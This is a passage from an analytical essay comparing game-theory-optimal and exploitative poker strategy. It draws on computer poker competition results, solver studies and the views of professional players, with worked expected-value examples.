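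These losses don't include frequency mistakes, which lose nothing against an opponent who never adjusts. Researchers can find some of these mistakes in large databases of hands between humans by comparing how often players bet, call and fold with a solver's frequencies. They can also check whether the differences shrink at higher stakes. *Recording and Describing Poker Hands* (2023) proposes an open database that would let researchers model an average player and build programs to exploit common human mistakes.

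Folded hands usually stay hidden, so a database shows how often players fold but not which hands they fold. If the solver's starting ranges are wrong, it may also report a mistake where there is none.

It is harder still to tell whether players closer to equilibrium win more. If results vary as much as they did in the Libratus match, confirming that one player wins 50 mbb/hand takes about 300,000 hands. Researchers can average over many players, but they then have to separate the effect of strategy from other differences between the players.

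Players who study solvers may also choose weaker opponents, stop when they are tired and take more notes on how people play, and any of these habits could raise their win rates. Win rates could also understate the benefit of playing close to equilibrium, because players who improve often move to higher stakes, where their opponents are better. Comparing players at the same stakes helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because people choose their stakes partly based on their past results.

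The former professional Liv Boeree told Scientific American that players who rejected solvers mostly got left behind. This suggests that studying equilibrium helps at high stakes, but it doesn't show that the money comes from playing an equilibrium strategy. A player can also use a solver to learn what normal play looks like and then exploit anyone who departs from it.

Among programs, researchers can calculate exploitability directly, and there it was a poor guide to winnings. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues measured seven entries in the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition:

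| Program | Exploitability, mbb/hand | Event won |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean-IRO | 135 | None |
| Hyperborean-TBR | 141 | None |
| GGValuta | 237 | None |
| Rockhopper | 300 | Elimination |
| GS6-IRO | 318 | None |
| PULPO | 399 | Total winnings |
| Littlerock | 422 | None |

PULPO's developers accepted more exploitability to win more from weak opponents. The programs closest to equilibrium did not win either event, though Hyperborean-IRO lost to Rockhopper by only 3 mbb/hand. None of these programs could inspect another's strategy and compute a best response to it, so they lost little by being highly exploitable. Human opponents can't do this either, but they can look for weaknesses and discuss them with other players.

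### What professionals recommend

In *Want to Win in Theory or in Real Life*, Galfond argues that players use equilibrium as an excuse for bad decisions. He describes someone who reaches the final round with one of the weakest hands in their range, which a solver would bluff. The pot is $80 and the bet is $80, but this opponent calls 90 percent of the time. The bluff loses an average of

0.9 × $80 − 0.1 × $80 = $64,

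while giving up costs nothing. Perfect balance across the rest of the range doesn't make this a good bet.

Galfond then considers a less clear case, in which the opponent calls 60 percent of the time and the bluff loses $16 on average. If the player is only 80 percent sure of this read, and the opponent otherwise calls half the time, the expected loss is $12.80, so giving up is still better. Galfond says he would usually trust such a read. He follows almost any read on an opponent, including a gut feeling, as long as his reads are right more often than not.

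That standard is high enough when a wrong read costs no more than a correct one gains. If the opponent in the last example might instead be calling only 40 percent of the time, giving up would miss a $16 profit, so the player should follow the read whenever it is more than 50 percent likely to be right. But in the earlier example, where the opponent folds 60 percent of the time and may switch to calling every bet, the bettor needed to be 83 percent sure.

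Galfond also calls equilibrium fragile, like a house of cards, because a tiny mistake by one player completely changes the other's best response. He is right about the change in strategy, but only a tiny amount of money is at stake in such a mistake, as in the final-round game.

Galfond also objects to how people review their play. After losing a big hand, they find that their play matched the solver's and stop there, even if they had evidence that this opponent played differently from the solver. A player who hates being bluffed may use the solver to justify a bad call, and a cautious player may use it to justify passing up a good bluff. Galfond doesn't object to studying equilibrium, or to using it as a default on days when a player is too unfocused to read opponents.

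The three players interviewed in Card Player's *Head Games* agree that exploiting weak opponents makes the most money, but they disagree about what to learn first. Vanessa Rousso, who studied game theory at university, recommends starting with equilibrium play because it works against anyone and makes opponents' mistakes easier to understand. Janda would start most people on basic exploitative play because he thinks equilibrium theory takes years to absorb and is hard to apply quickly at the table. Equilibrium theory becomes more important against opponents with few weaknesses, when a player may gain more by fixing their own weaknesses.

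Derric Haynie, a cash-game professional, treats equilibrium as a default for new opponents and confusing situations. He would deviate from it whenever he saw an opponent make a clear mistake, even if that opponent was a great player. He admits he hadn't played close to equilibrium for most of his career.

Janda overstates the theory when he says that an optimal strategy beats every strategy that isn't optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, always throwing rock isn't optimal, but it breaks even against the optimal strategy of throwing rock, paper and scissors at random with equal probability.

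The strongest argument for studying equilibrium is that players need a reference to recognise mistakes. In the game with three rounds of pot-sized bets, 70 percent of the balanced bettor's first bets are bluffs. Someone who knew only the final-round figure of one third would think this bettor was bluffing far too often, and would call too much. The solver's answer shows which frequencies are unusual, although it doesn't show how a particular opponent plays.

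Several of these people have a commercial interest in the debate. Galfond's essay advertises his courses, one of which covers exploitative play. Janda makes training videos and wrote a book on theoretically sound poker, and Haynie wrote a poker book. GTO Wizard, which argues that equilibrium play profits from every human opponent, sells solver software. Boeree had retired from professional poker in 2019 and worked as a science communicator, so she had less obvious reason to promote solvers.

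### Exploit the weak, balance against the strong

Most professionals combine the two approaches. Scientific American reports that some teachers advise players to start a tournament by playing close to equilibrium and to exploit opponents only after observing their weaknesses. Galfond exploits weaker players ruthlessly, defends against stronger ones and does some of each against equals.

Programmers have tried to automate the same compromise. *Beyond Game Theory Optimal* (2025) describes programs that learn an equilibrium baseline by playing themselves and then adapt to opponents "without becoming exploitable themselves". Taken literally, that condition would allow very little exploitation, because every strategy outside equilibrium is exploitable.

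Libratus's results are good evidence for the advice to play a balanced strategy against strong opponents, but human players can't reproduce its strategy. Claudico also aimed for equilibrium and still lost to specialists by 92 mbb/hand. A person playing from memory of solver output probably approximates equilibrium much less closely than Claudico did, so trying to play a balanced strategy offers limited protection, though it may still be better than trying to exploit an expert. Polaris, the only adaptive program in these matches, played too few hands to settle the question.

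The advice to exploit weak opponents rests mostly on experiments between programs and on professionals' experience. AlphaExploitem won more than twice as much from crude opponents in Leduc hold'em as equilibrium play did. But exploitation doesn't always win more against a weak opponent, since StratFormer won less than equilibrium play did against one that called slightly too often. None of the human matches compared the two approaches against amateurs.

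An opponent's overall strength is also an imprecise guide to when a player should exploit. The decision depends on the size of the opponent's mistake, how sure the player is of it and how likely the opponent is to adjust. A strong professional may have one obvious habit worth exploiting, as Haynie suggests, while a weak player may be too erratic for anyone to predict in a particular situation. Equilibrium play already profits from many of the erratic player's mistakes.

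The compromise also requires players to judge their own ability, and the weaker player in a two-player match may not know they are weaker. If both players believe they are better, both will try to exploit the other, and the weaker one will be making the mistake Galfond warns against. Short-term results don't quickly correct this belief, since Polk and Sandholm still disagreed about who had won after 80,000 hands.

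Finally, the compromise assumes that weak players rarely adjust and strong players adjust quickly. This is plausible, but the matches with programs don't measure how quickly people notice and respond to an exploit. That speed matters a great deal. Against the caller who folds 60 percent of the time, for example, bluffing every worthless hand is worthwhile only if it works for more than five times as many hands as the caller then exploits it.
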